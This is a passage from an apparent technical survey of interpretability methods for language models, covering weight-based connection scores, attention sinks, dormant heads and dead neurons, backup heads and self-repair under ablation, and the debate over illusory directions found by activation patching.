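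TWERA can also distort the ranking by giving small virtual weights high scores. If a source has an average activation of 30 when the target is active, a virtual weight of 0.1 gets a score of 3. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA scores, so the co-activation statistics did more than remove interference. The scores also leave out influence that travels through attention heads.

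Inhibition is a more serious problem. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress features that mean "can't answer". If one feature always keeps another from turning on, the two are never active together, so the connection scores zero even though removing it would change the output. The effectiveness score that Turner and colleagues later used handles this better because it recomputes the target feature's activation without the weight, which shows whether the weight was keeping the feature off. Otherwise they found the two kinds of score quite similar, and they don't expect further refinements to help as much as a better basis would.

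Ameisen and colleagues also checked how many connections were ever used. They took 1,000 features that are active on addition problems, computed all the virtual weights into and out of them, and recorded activations on about 150 million tokens. They counted a connection as unused if its two features were never active together. Among the smallest weights, often fewer than 10% were used. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused. Turner and colleagues attribute this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix that describes it refers to the 18-layer model.

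Ameisen and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since the sample may have missed rare texts in which the features are active together. A large negative weight may also seem unused because it prevents the target feature from becoming active.

Restricting the inputs was the cleaner remedy where it was possible. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on two-digit addition problems, most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed features for sums ending in 5. This works because researchers can list all 10,000 problems. Researchers still use TWERA as a practical aid. A 2026 study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses TWERA to rank the later features that a feature feeds, and finds that the ranking helps to distinguish features that otherwise look alike.

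### Links in the weights and links on a prompt

Another way to test a strong connection is to see whether it also appears when the model processes a particular text. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, did this with transcoders for three small models. They assume that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others, so their method, WeightLens, collects a feature's strongest links to tokens and to earlier features. It then runs the model on each of these tokens by itself and keeps only the ones that activate the feature.

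The main case study is a layer-20 feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all". Judging by the weights, two of its strongest inputs are features in layers 18 and 16. Both also contributed strongly when the model read "The team completed all", as did a link further back, from a layer-0 feature to the layer-18 feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the strongest links between features tend to hold across contexts. They don't claim that these links appear in every text containing "all", and the comparison covers only one prompt.

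The same feature's strongest direct links to tokens were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". These links were essentially random, and none of the three tokens activates the feature. The token that mattered most on the prompt was "all", whose embedding contributed 8.91 to the feature's input, slightly more than the 8.03 from the layer-18 feature. The layer-18 feature's own token links were right. Its strongest were to "All", "all" and "ALL", and the embedding of "all" contributed 60.67 to its input.

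| Gemma feature | Strong link in the weights | Result of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| "all", layer 20 | Layer-18 feature for "all" | Contributes strongly on the test prompt |
| "all", layer 20 | "Penh", "Gaulle", "Permanente" | None activates the feature |
| Insects that live on plants, layer 21 | Feature for questions and FAQs | The validation step filters it out as unrelated |
| Plotting code, layer 3 | Layer-2 feature for "plots" and "plotted" | Neither word activates the feature on its own |

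The plotting example shows a weakness in the validation step. The layer-3 feature responds to Python code that draws charts, so a link from a feature for "plots" is probably meaningful. But the link fails the test because a single word is not code. A feature that needs several conditions at once will often fail a test that supplies only one.

WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions were about as good as descriptions based on the texts that most activate a feature, except on purity, which measures whether a feature is active only on inputs that match its description. They scored lower on purity because they miss contexts in which the feature is also active. Where WeightLens failed, the text-based descriptions were also poor, so many of those features are hard to describe by any current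 method.

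## Heads and neurons that are silent on some inputs

A large weight between two features may go unused because the features are never active together. The same can happen to a whole head or neuron, which may contribute almost nothing on one kind of text. Such a component is dormant on that input distribution, and may be busy on another. A component can look dormant for different reasons, with different consequences for anyone who plans to ignore or delete it:

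- It never fires. For a neuron with a cut-off at zero, this means that its input is negative on every text the model could receive. Deleting it changes nothing.
- It fires only on rare inputs. In a sample without those inputs, nobody could tell it from a neuron that never fires. Deleting it removes whatever it does on them.
- It fires without effect. The neuron is active, or the head writes a sizeable vector, but the output doesn't depend on it, as with the copier whose work a second head cancelled.

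(Some components also stay quiet until somebody removes another one, which is a separate problem for ablation.)

### Attention sinks

A neuron can output zero, but an attention head can't attend to nothing, because softmax makes its proportions add up to one. Many heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. It has little effect if the first token's value vector is small. Suppose the head gives a proportion $a$ of its attention to the first token, whose value vector after multiplication by $W_O$ is $v_1$, and no other value vector is longer than $V$. Then the length of the head's output is at most

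$$a\,\lVert v_1\rVert + (1-a)\,V$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other value vectors have length at most 5, then its output has length at most 0.095 + 0.25 = 0.345. If the first token's value vector had length 5 instead, the same attention pattern would give an output of length at least 4.5. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists BERT, LLaMA, OLMo and image transformers among the models where researchers have confirmed that sink tokens have small value vectors.

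Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied how attention sinks arise in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They trained it on sequences of characters in which each character usually depends only on the one before. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger. The trained head attends to the character before the trigger when it has to copy, and mostly to the start token otherwise. When they zeroed the head's output, the model predicted the copied characters worse than guessing would, but its predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before.

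Guo and colleagues' analysis of training explains why the start token's value vector is small. When the head has nothing useful to add, the loss falls if attention moves to the token whose value vector does the least harm. Once most of the attention is on the start token, a large value vector there would disturb all the predictions where the head has nothing to add, so training shrinks it. The smaller value vector makes the start token an even better place to attend. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, which can give every token zero attention, the model learned the task without a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves for a similar task that a softmax head needs a sink and a ReLU head doesn't.

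Some first-layer sinks are visible in the weights, because heads in that layer read token embeddings directly. Guo and colleagues examined one such head in Llama 3.1 8B on a short test phrase. Every token's query was nearly perpendicular to every key except the start token's, and the start token's value vector was close to zero. Sinks in later layers depend on what earlier layers write. In a deeper version of the toy model, a sink in the second attention layer disappeared when Guo and colleagues zeroed the first layer's output. A QK circuit calculated from raw embeddings would probably miss a sink like that.

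A head with an attention sink isn't always idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues found two kinds of head in image transformers whose attention patterns look alike. In the first kind, the sink's value vector is less than a fifth of the usual length, so the head adds almost nothing. In the second, the value vector has an ordinary length, and the head adds roughly the same vector at every position. Setting the sinks' value vectors to zero made little difference to the model's final layer for the first kind, but it did make a difference for the second. Sinks in language models can differ in the same way. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a sink with a large value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions.

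Even a sink with a tiny value vector affects the network, because it keeps the head's attention away from other tokens. When Fesser and colleagues removed the attention to such a sink, the final layer changed considerably, presumably because the attention went to tokens whose value vectors weren't small. So although the network can do without the head's output on those inputs, it still needs the sink to keep that output small.

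### A head that is active on code

The experimenters chose the triggers in the toy model, but in a language model researchers have to find the inputs on which a head becomes active. Guo and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on Wikipedia articles and on code from GitHub. Head L16H25 attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia and to a variety of other tokens on code. When they zeroed the head's output, the loss rose significantly on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia.

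Zero is a fair replacement for the head's output on Wikipedia, because the output there is normally close to zero. On code, part of the rise in loss may come from removing the head's average output, so the result doesn't show what the head does on code.

Guo and colleagues picked this head because the condition that activates it is easy to describe. They also show two heads from the same layer whose conditions are less clear. L16H28 shows the opposite pattern and is more dormant on code and more active on Wikipedia. L16H20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but they saw no difference between the two datasets. A head is dormant or active at a particular position in a text, so "dormant on Wikipedia" is shorthand for dormant at most positions in Wikipedia articles. The inputs that activate a head may or may not match the category a dataset is named for.

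### Scoring inactive heads

How many heads are inactive at once depends a good deal on how one recognises them. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared six measurements:

| Measurement | A head counts as inactive if the result is |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | high |
| Average spread (entropy) of attention over tokens | low |
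| Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Length of the head's output at the last position | low |
| Average length of the head's output | low |

Each measurement has a raw version and one divided by the layer's average, which makes 12 scores. The researchers tested them on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. On each run of the model, they used a score to select the inactive heads and zeroed all of them together. They recorded the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

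| Model | Heads zeroed, first-token attention | Heads zeroed, best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The last column has a built-in advantage because it gives the result of whichever of the 12 scores did best for that model on this exam. The advantage is probably small, since one score, the average length of the output relative to the layer, was the best for eight models and among the top three for 13.

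First-token attention misses silent heads that spread their attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors. It also selects heads that attend heavily to the first token but still write something substantial. When the researchers set each score to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, first-token attention also selected fewer than 19% of the heads that any value or output score selected, compared with about 10% expected from random selection.

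The first-token score also changes with the dataset. Counting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive required a cut-off of 7.7% of attention on MMLU, which is too little to be much of a sink. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the cut-off was 26.5%. The selected heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. For the output score, the cut-off stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 of the layer's average on three datasets, and the share of inactive heads in each layer was stable. But two datasets can have the same share of inactive heads in a layer even if different heads are inactive.

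The researchers selected heads anew on every run, so a head they zeroed for one question may have been essential for the next. The 12.2% average therefore doesn't mean that an eighth of the heads could be deleted permanently. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam is also weak evidence of how well the model would write ordinary text without those heads.

### Dead neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted the neurons in the OPT models that never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens. The sample included encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal documents and medical abstracts. OPT's neurons set negative values to zero, so a neuron that doesn't fire outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons stayed at zero on every token. Nearly all of these dead neurons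 were in the first half of the network.

Voita and colleagues note that the silent neurons may be unable to fire or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The sample is too small to rule out the second possibility. A neuron that fires on average once in 10 million tokens would have a 14% chance of staying silent for 20 million, by the same calculation as for the copier's rare trigger. In a training run of a trillion tokens, the same neuron would fire about 100,000 times, often enough to learn something.

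This is more plausible because many of the neurons that did fire in these layers were very selective. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that each respond to a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word. One fires on "weather" and its capitalised forms, and its output weights raise the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lower the score of "weather". On text without that word, this neuron would look dead. Other neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text, so a sample of fragments from the middle of documents would miss them.

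Counts from different studies are hard to compare because "dead" has several definitions:

- *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) penalises activations during training and finds over 30% of neurons inactive at the penalty it recommends. It counts a neuron as dead if it stays at zero for one training step of about a million tokens. A neuron that fires once in a million tokens would count as dead in about 37% of steps.
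- *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and more in the early layers of Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. A likely reason is that the first three use a smooth function, SiLU, in place of the cut-off. SiLU gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, so these neurons are hardly ever exactly zero.
- Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, combine two signs. A neuron is dead if its activations are below 5% of the typical size in its layer and it would also receive almost no update if training continued.

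Dewulf and colleagues suspected that Muon, a popular rule for turning gradients into weight updates, could cause neurons to die. Muon adjusts the update for a whole layer at once, and neurons that start with small gradients can keep getting small updates until they stop contributing. In Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, the team found about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of first-layer neurons were dead.

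A dead neuron can also become active again while the model is still training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) notes that this can happen even if the neuron's own weights stay the same, because changes in the embedding and attention layers alter its inputs.

### Carrying a finding to other inputs

For dead neurons, at least, findings on one dataset seem to carry over well to others. Dewulf and colleagues repeated their count on four datasets, two of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. In both models, about 99.8% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four. They call the check preliminary, partly because the models' training data is unpublished. Still, the overlap suggests that most of these neurons are inactive in general, and not just specialized for a subject that one dataset left out.

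Interpretations of active neurons are less dependable. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes the usual way to interpret a neuron, which is to run the model on many sentences, collect the ones that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. For neurons in the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, the top sentences often seemed to share a single simple concept. When the researchers repeated this with another dataset, they found a different pattern, because each dataset contained only some of the sentences that could activate a neuron. They recommend testing any such interpretation on several datasets.

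*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice. Each neuron it studies promotes one particular next token, and the prompts that most activated these neurons came from at least two different parts of a mixed training corpus. The paper acknowledges that the test could still be misleading for a neuron that fires most strongly in only one kind of text.

The choice of inputs also affects which circuit researchers find. A circuit here is a small set of connections between heads and MLPs that is enough to perform a task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The model sees random words, some of which then repeat, as in A B C D … A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed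 control set. They ran three searches per set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Each search resample-ablates connections one at a time and discards those that barely affect the output.

The extra connections that the search found for one band also helped on the others. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, adding them to the connections common to all five sets raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the rest. The circuits still showed some signs of specialisation. Circuits for the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits for different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. Repeated searches on the same band also gave different connections each time. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches,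 although the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. Many of the unstable connections came from heads that mostly attend to the first token or spread their attention over many tokens.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that the inputs influence which one it picks. The evidence for this is good, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supported the same conclusion. But a circuit can still work better on some inputs than on others. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands of words got 92% of examples with more common words right, while circuits found on the two more common bands got only 72% right with rarer words. Common words apparently let the search discard some connections that the model needs for rare ones. Moving from encyclopedia articles to code changes the inputs much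 more than varying the frequency of random words does, so circuits may transfer less well there.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under the first cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the final token and copy what followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. In six of the trained models, removing the attention heads from three layers impaired copying but left the memorised answers intact. Removing the MLPs from those layers did the reverse. The method detected the difference between the rules. Circuits for different rules shared far fewer connections than repeated circuits for the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help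 with the other.

Someone who tested these models only with the second cue would find that the attention heads in those layers contribute nothing, and might delete them, leaving the models unable to copy properly. If the tests used only the first cue, the heads would seem indispensable, and the tester might assume the models need them for every answer.

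## Backup components and patches that wake unused pathways

A head can stay inactive on inputs it could handle because another head has already done the job. If someone ablates the active head, the backup takes over and the output hardly changes, so the active head looks unimportant. Patching can cause the opposite error. Copying activations along a well-chosen direction can change the output through a part of the network that does nothing in normal runs, which makes that part look important.

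### Name movers and their backups

The best-known case of backup comes from the names task (indirect object identification), in which GPT-2 Small has to supply the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. These include the inhibition heads and three name movers, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, which copy the right name to the output. Over 100,000 test sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

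The copying is visible in the weights. Wang and colleagues passed each name's representation through a mover's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether that name had one of the five highest logits. It did for more than 95% of names in all three movers, compared with less than 20% in an average head.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average on sentences that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads now wrote the right name to the output, which they called backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these resembled ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off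 random parts of a network and could teach the rest to compensate.

### Two heads that can each do the job

Two small made-up networks show what single ablations miss. Each chooses between a right name and a wrong one, and the wrong name's logit is always 0.

In the shared network, heads A and B each add 4 to the correct name's logit, and a later neuron subtracts any combined amount above 4. In the backup network, A adds 4, and B reads what A wrote and adds only enough to bring the total to 4.

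| Heads removed | Shared network: A, B, neuron | Backup network: A, B | Logit difference in both | Loss in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, −4 | 4, 0 | 4 | 0.018 |
| A | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 | 0.018 |
| B | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 | 0.018 |
| A and B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

Removing one head at a time has no effect in either network, so someone who relied on single ablations would conclude that neither head matters. Removing both heads raises the loss by 0.675 in each network. Joint ablation therefore doesn't distinguish the two networks, even though B does nothing in the backup network until A is removed. Recording what each head writes in the intact networks does distinguish them.

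Philosophers have the same trouble with causation. Under a simple test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Removing either shot alone would not have saved him, so by this test neither caused his death. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the shared network is an example. In preemption, the second assassin holds fire and would have shot only if the first had missed. The test then wrongly implies that the first assassin did not cause the death, just as ablation wrongly implies that head A did not cause the backup network's output.

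McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, suggest using Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality to decide which component is responsible. Halpern allows the tester to hold other variables at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. In the backup network, removing A while holding B at 0 cuts the logit difference from 4 to 0, so A is a cause. Removing B while holding A at 4 changes nothing. In the shared network, removing either head while holding the neuron at −4 cuts the difference to 0, so both heads are causes.

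Researchers measure a component's direct effect by altering its output, freezing everything after it, and recording the change in a logit. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because it lets later components react.

### Self-repair beyond one task

McGrath and colleagues compared the total and direct effects of ablation in Chinchilla 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs it produced on 15 other prompts. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because an ablation can also break later steps.

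Two reactions explained the gap, and they match the two made-up networks. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. The reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

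Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing with individual heads on ordinary training text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where both terms refer to the correct next token, and DE is the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to that token's logit and resample ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many late-layer heads showed self-repair in every model family they tested, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

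Part of the repair requires no other head or neuron. The scale factor $S$ in the final normalisation is proportional to the length of the residual-stream vector. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow. If nothing else reacts, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

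Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the scale factor falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, almost the same as in the example above. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

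Much of the remaining compensation came from a few neurons that had been counteracting the head and did so less when it was removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on the names task and added up how much more every later head then contributed to the logit difference. The two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of this self-repair, because they had less to suppress once the movers were gone. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name that the movers are copying, as a calculation from the weights showed, so they attend to it more when the movers are ablated.

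It is unclear what the backup heads detect. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the correct name's unembedding direction from the name movers' output, most backup heads behaved about as before, so the signal that holds them back must lie mostly in other directions. Rushing and Nanda also observed these heads copying names on more general text where other heads had not already done so, which means they do not always act as backups.

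### Joint ablation and graded ablation

Wang and colleagues proposed a test that can reveal when a circuit leaves out backups. A circuit is complete if it keeps behaving like the whole model after the same heads are removed from both. A circuit containing only A would match the backup network perfectly until someone removed A. Testing every subset of 26 heads is infeasible, so they sampled some at random, tried whole classes of heads, and searched for the subsets that made the circuit and the model differ most. In the worst case the search found, the circuit's logit difference was 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete even though it includes the backup heads.

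Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups directly. They remove a known set of components $S$ and measure how much more each remaining component $u$ then matters:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed after }S) - \mathcal{E}(u\text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities as in Turner and colleagues' effectiveness score. If $S$ contains only head A, B scores above zero in both made-up networks. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component.

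On the names task, they confirmed that the backups matter: removing the three movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Their score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth. The 94% dropped to 40%, so the score wasn't just finding heads that react to any disturbance. They also applied Halpern's test in practice by removing the movers while holding the heads the score had found at their outputs from the intact model. The model's preference for the right name dropped sharply.

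The method takes two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, whereas testing every pair of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint ablations. But the researcher has to specify which set to remove, so the method extends a circuit that somebody has already partly found.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether components switch on at all. They gave four language models matched true and false statements and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal in these neurons gradually. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is a neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. For a later component $r$, they fitted

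$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $E_r$ is how much the component supports the right verdict. A component that switches on when the signal fails would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the responses were close to straight lines. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the component helps more as the signal weakens. On the names task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a steady opposing force that ablation releases.

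The straight lines are good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that the components were already opposing the answer. A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model can fit the same equation, because a component with own = 2 and $\gamma$ = −2 contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 at a dose of 0. Some of the measured components did oppose the answer in the intact model, including one neuron in Gemma-2-9B whose contribution started at −2.1.

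Ahmad and colleagues also used the weights to compute how well the direction that the main neurons write aligns with the direction that each later component reads. This alignment is a virtual weight with the lengths divided out. Its rank correlation with the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment correlated about as strongly with the component's contribution in the intact model, so it may not be specific to self-repair.

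Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the scale factor while ablating, patching single paths instead of whole outputs, or avoiding zero ablation. They don't think self-repair ruins the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components could be wrongly included in the circuit or left out of it.

### A direction that opens an unused route

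Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole head or layer, such as one direction that might represent a concept. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, from an activation $a'$ on another input into the current activation $a$, they replace only the component along $v$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction $v$ can produce the expected change in the output even if the network never uses $v$. Such a direction combines what they call a disconnected part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect anything later in the network, and a dormant part, which stays constant on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

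A layer with two hidden values is enough for an example. On input $x$ its activation is $(x, 0)$, and it adds twice its second value to the output and ignores its first. The input also reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer, so the network computes

$$\text{output} = x + 2h_2 = x$$

The layer contributes nothing. Now patch along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, taking the activation from a run with input 5 and putting it into a run with input 1:

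1. The components along the direction are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. They differ only because the first value differs.
2. The patch adds the difference, $4/\sqrt2$, times the direction, which is $(2, 2)$. Half of the variation in the first value has moved into the second.
3. The activation is now $(3, 2)$. The layer reads the 2 and adds 4, so the output is 5.

| Patched part of the activation | Activation afterwards | Output |
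|---|---|---|
| First value | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both values | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2) | 5 |
| Direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | (3, −2) | −3 |

Only the mixed directions have any effect, and judging by the output alone, the layer seems to store the input along $(1,1)$. Given the last row, the layer may instead carry the input along two directions whose effects always cancel.

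MLP layers in transformers leave plenty of room for patches to activate unused pathways. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write into a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues argue that when two components communicate through the stream, an unused MLP layer between them will usually contain a direction that activates such a pathway when patched. The layer's neurons respond to the signal between the components, and its output weights can write in almost any direction, including the one that the later component reads.

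Makelov and colleagues tested this on the names task. The inhibition heads send the name movers information about whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, although Wang and colleagues had found that it made no significant contribution. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A score of 0% means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a score above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

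| Patched at layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
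| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like $(1,1)$ in the small example. Most of its effect vanishes without the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer does nothing useful. The direction in the residual stream keeps its effect in both checks. These results come from sentences with new names, objects and templates, so the MLP direction's effect isn't limited to the examples used to train it. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

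In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but these directions failed the same checks. The result also bears on ROME, an editing method that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to one MLP layer's output weights. Earlier researchers had noticed that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction, and the imitation stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

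### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, call these cases "simply discoveries about distributed representations". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next weight matrix maps to zero, so a good direction will usually overlap with the disconnected part. This is true even of single neurons. In GPT-2 Small, on average, three quarters of the squared length of a neuron's direction lies in the part of the space that the layer's output weights map to zero.

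Their main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It is the network above with the bypass moved inside the layer as a third hidden value, so the activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output clearly comes from the third value. But when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of that value's direction, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is left, and patching along it from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. By the test above, the true route would count as an illusion.

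The 1.8 depends on using the leftover vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which gives 5, so the third value passes. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)$ also passes, because this output depends on only one direction and the connected part of every vector lies along it. The test therefore can't separate the two directions here, though it can when the bypass is outside the layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty, which is that a rotation of the three hidden values can put the misleading direction in the place of the true one. They reply that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work in real models, so the boundaries between them aren't arbitrary.

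Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. They take the 4.2% flip rate to mean that the experiment found nothing, and they point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer, as when a probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the average logit difference here was about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall takes the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Their objection to the factual experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Even so, an overfitted direction that passes a patching test is an example of the problem.

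The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the names task, patching the residual stream at layer 8 flipped about 70% of predictions, and patching the MLP flipped 4%. The groups disagree about what would show that a network uses a direction.

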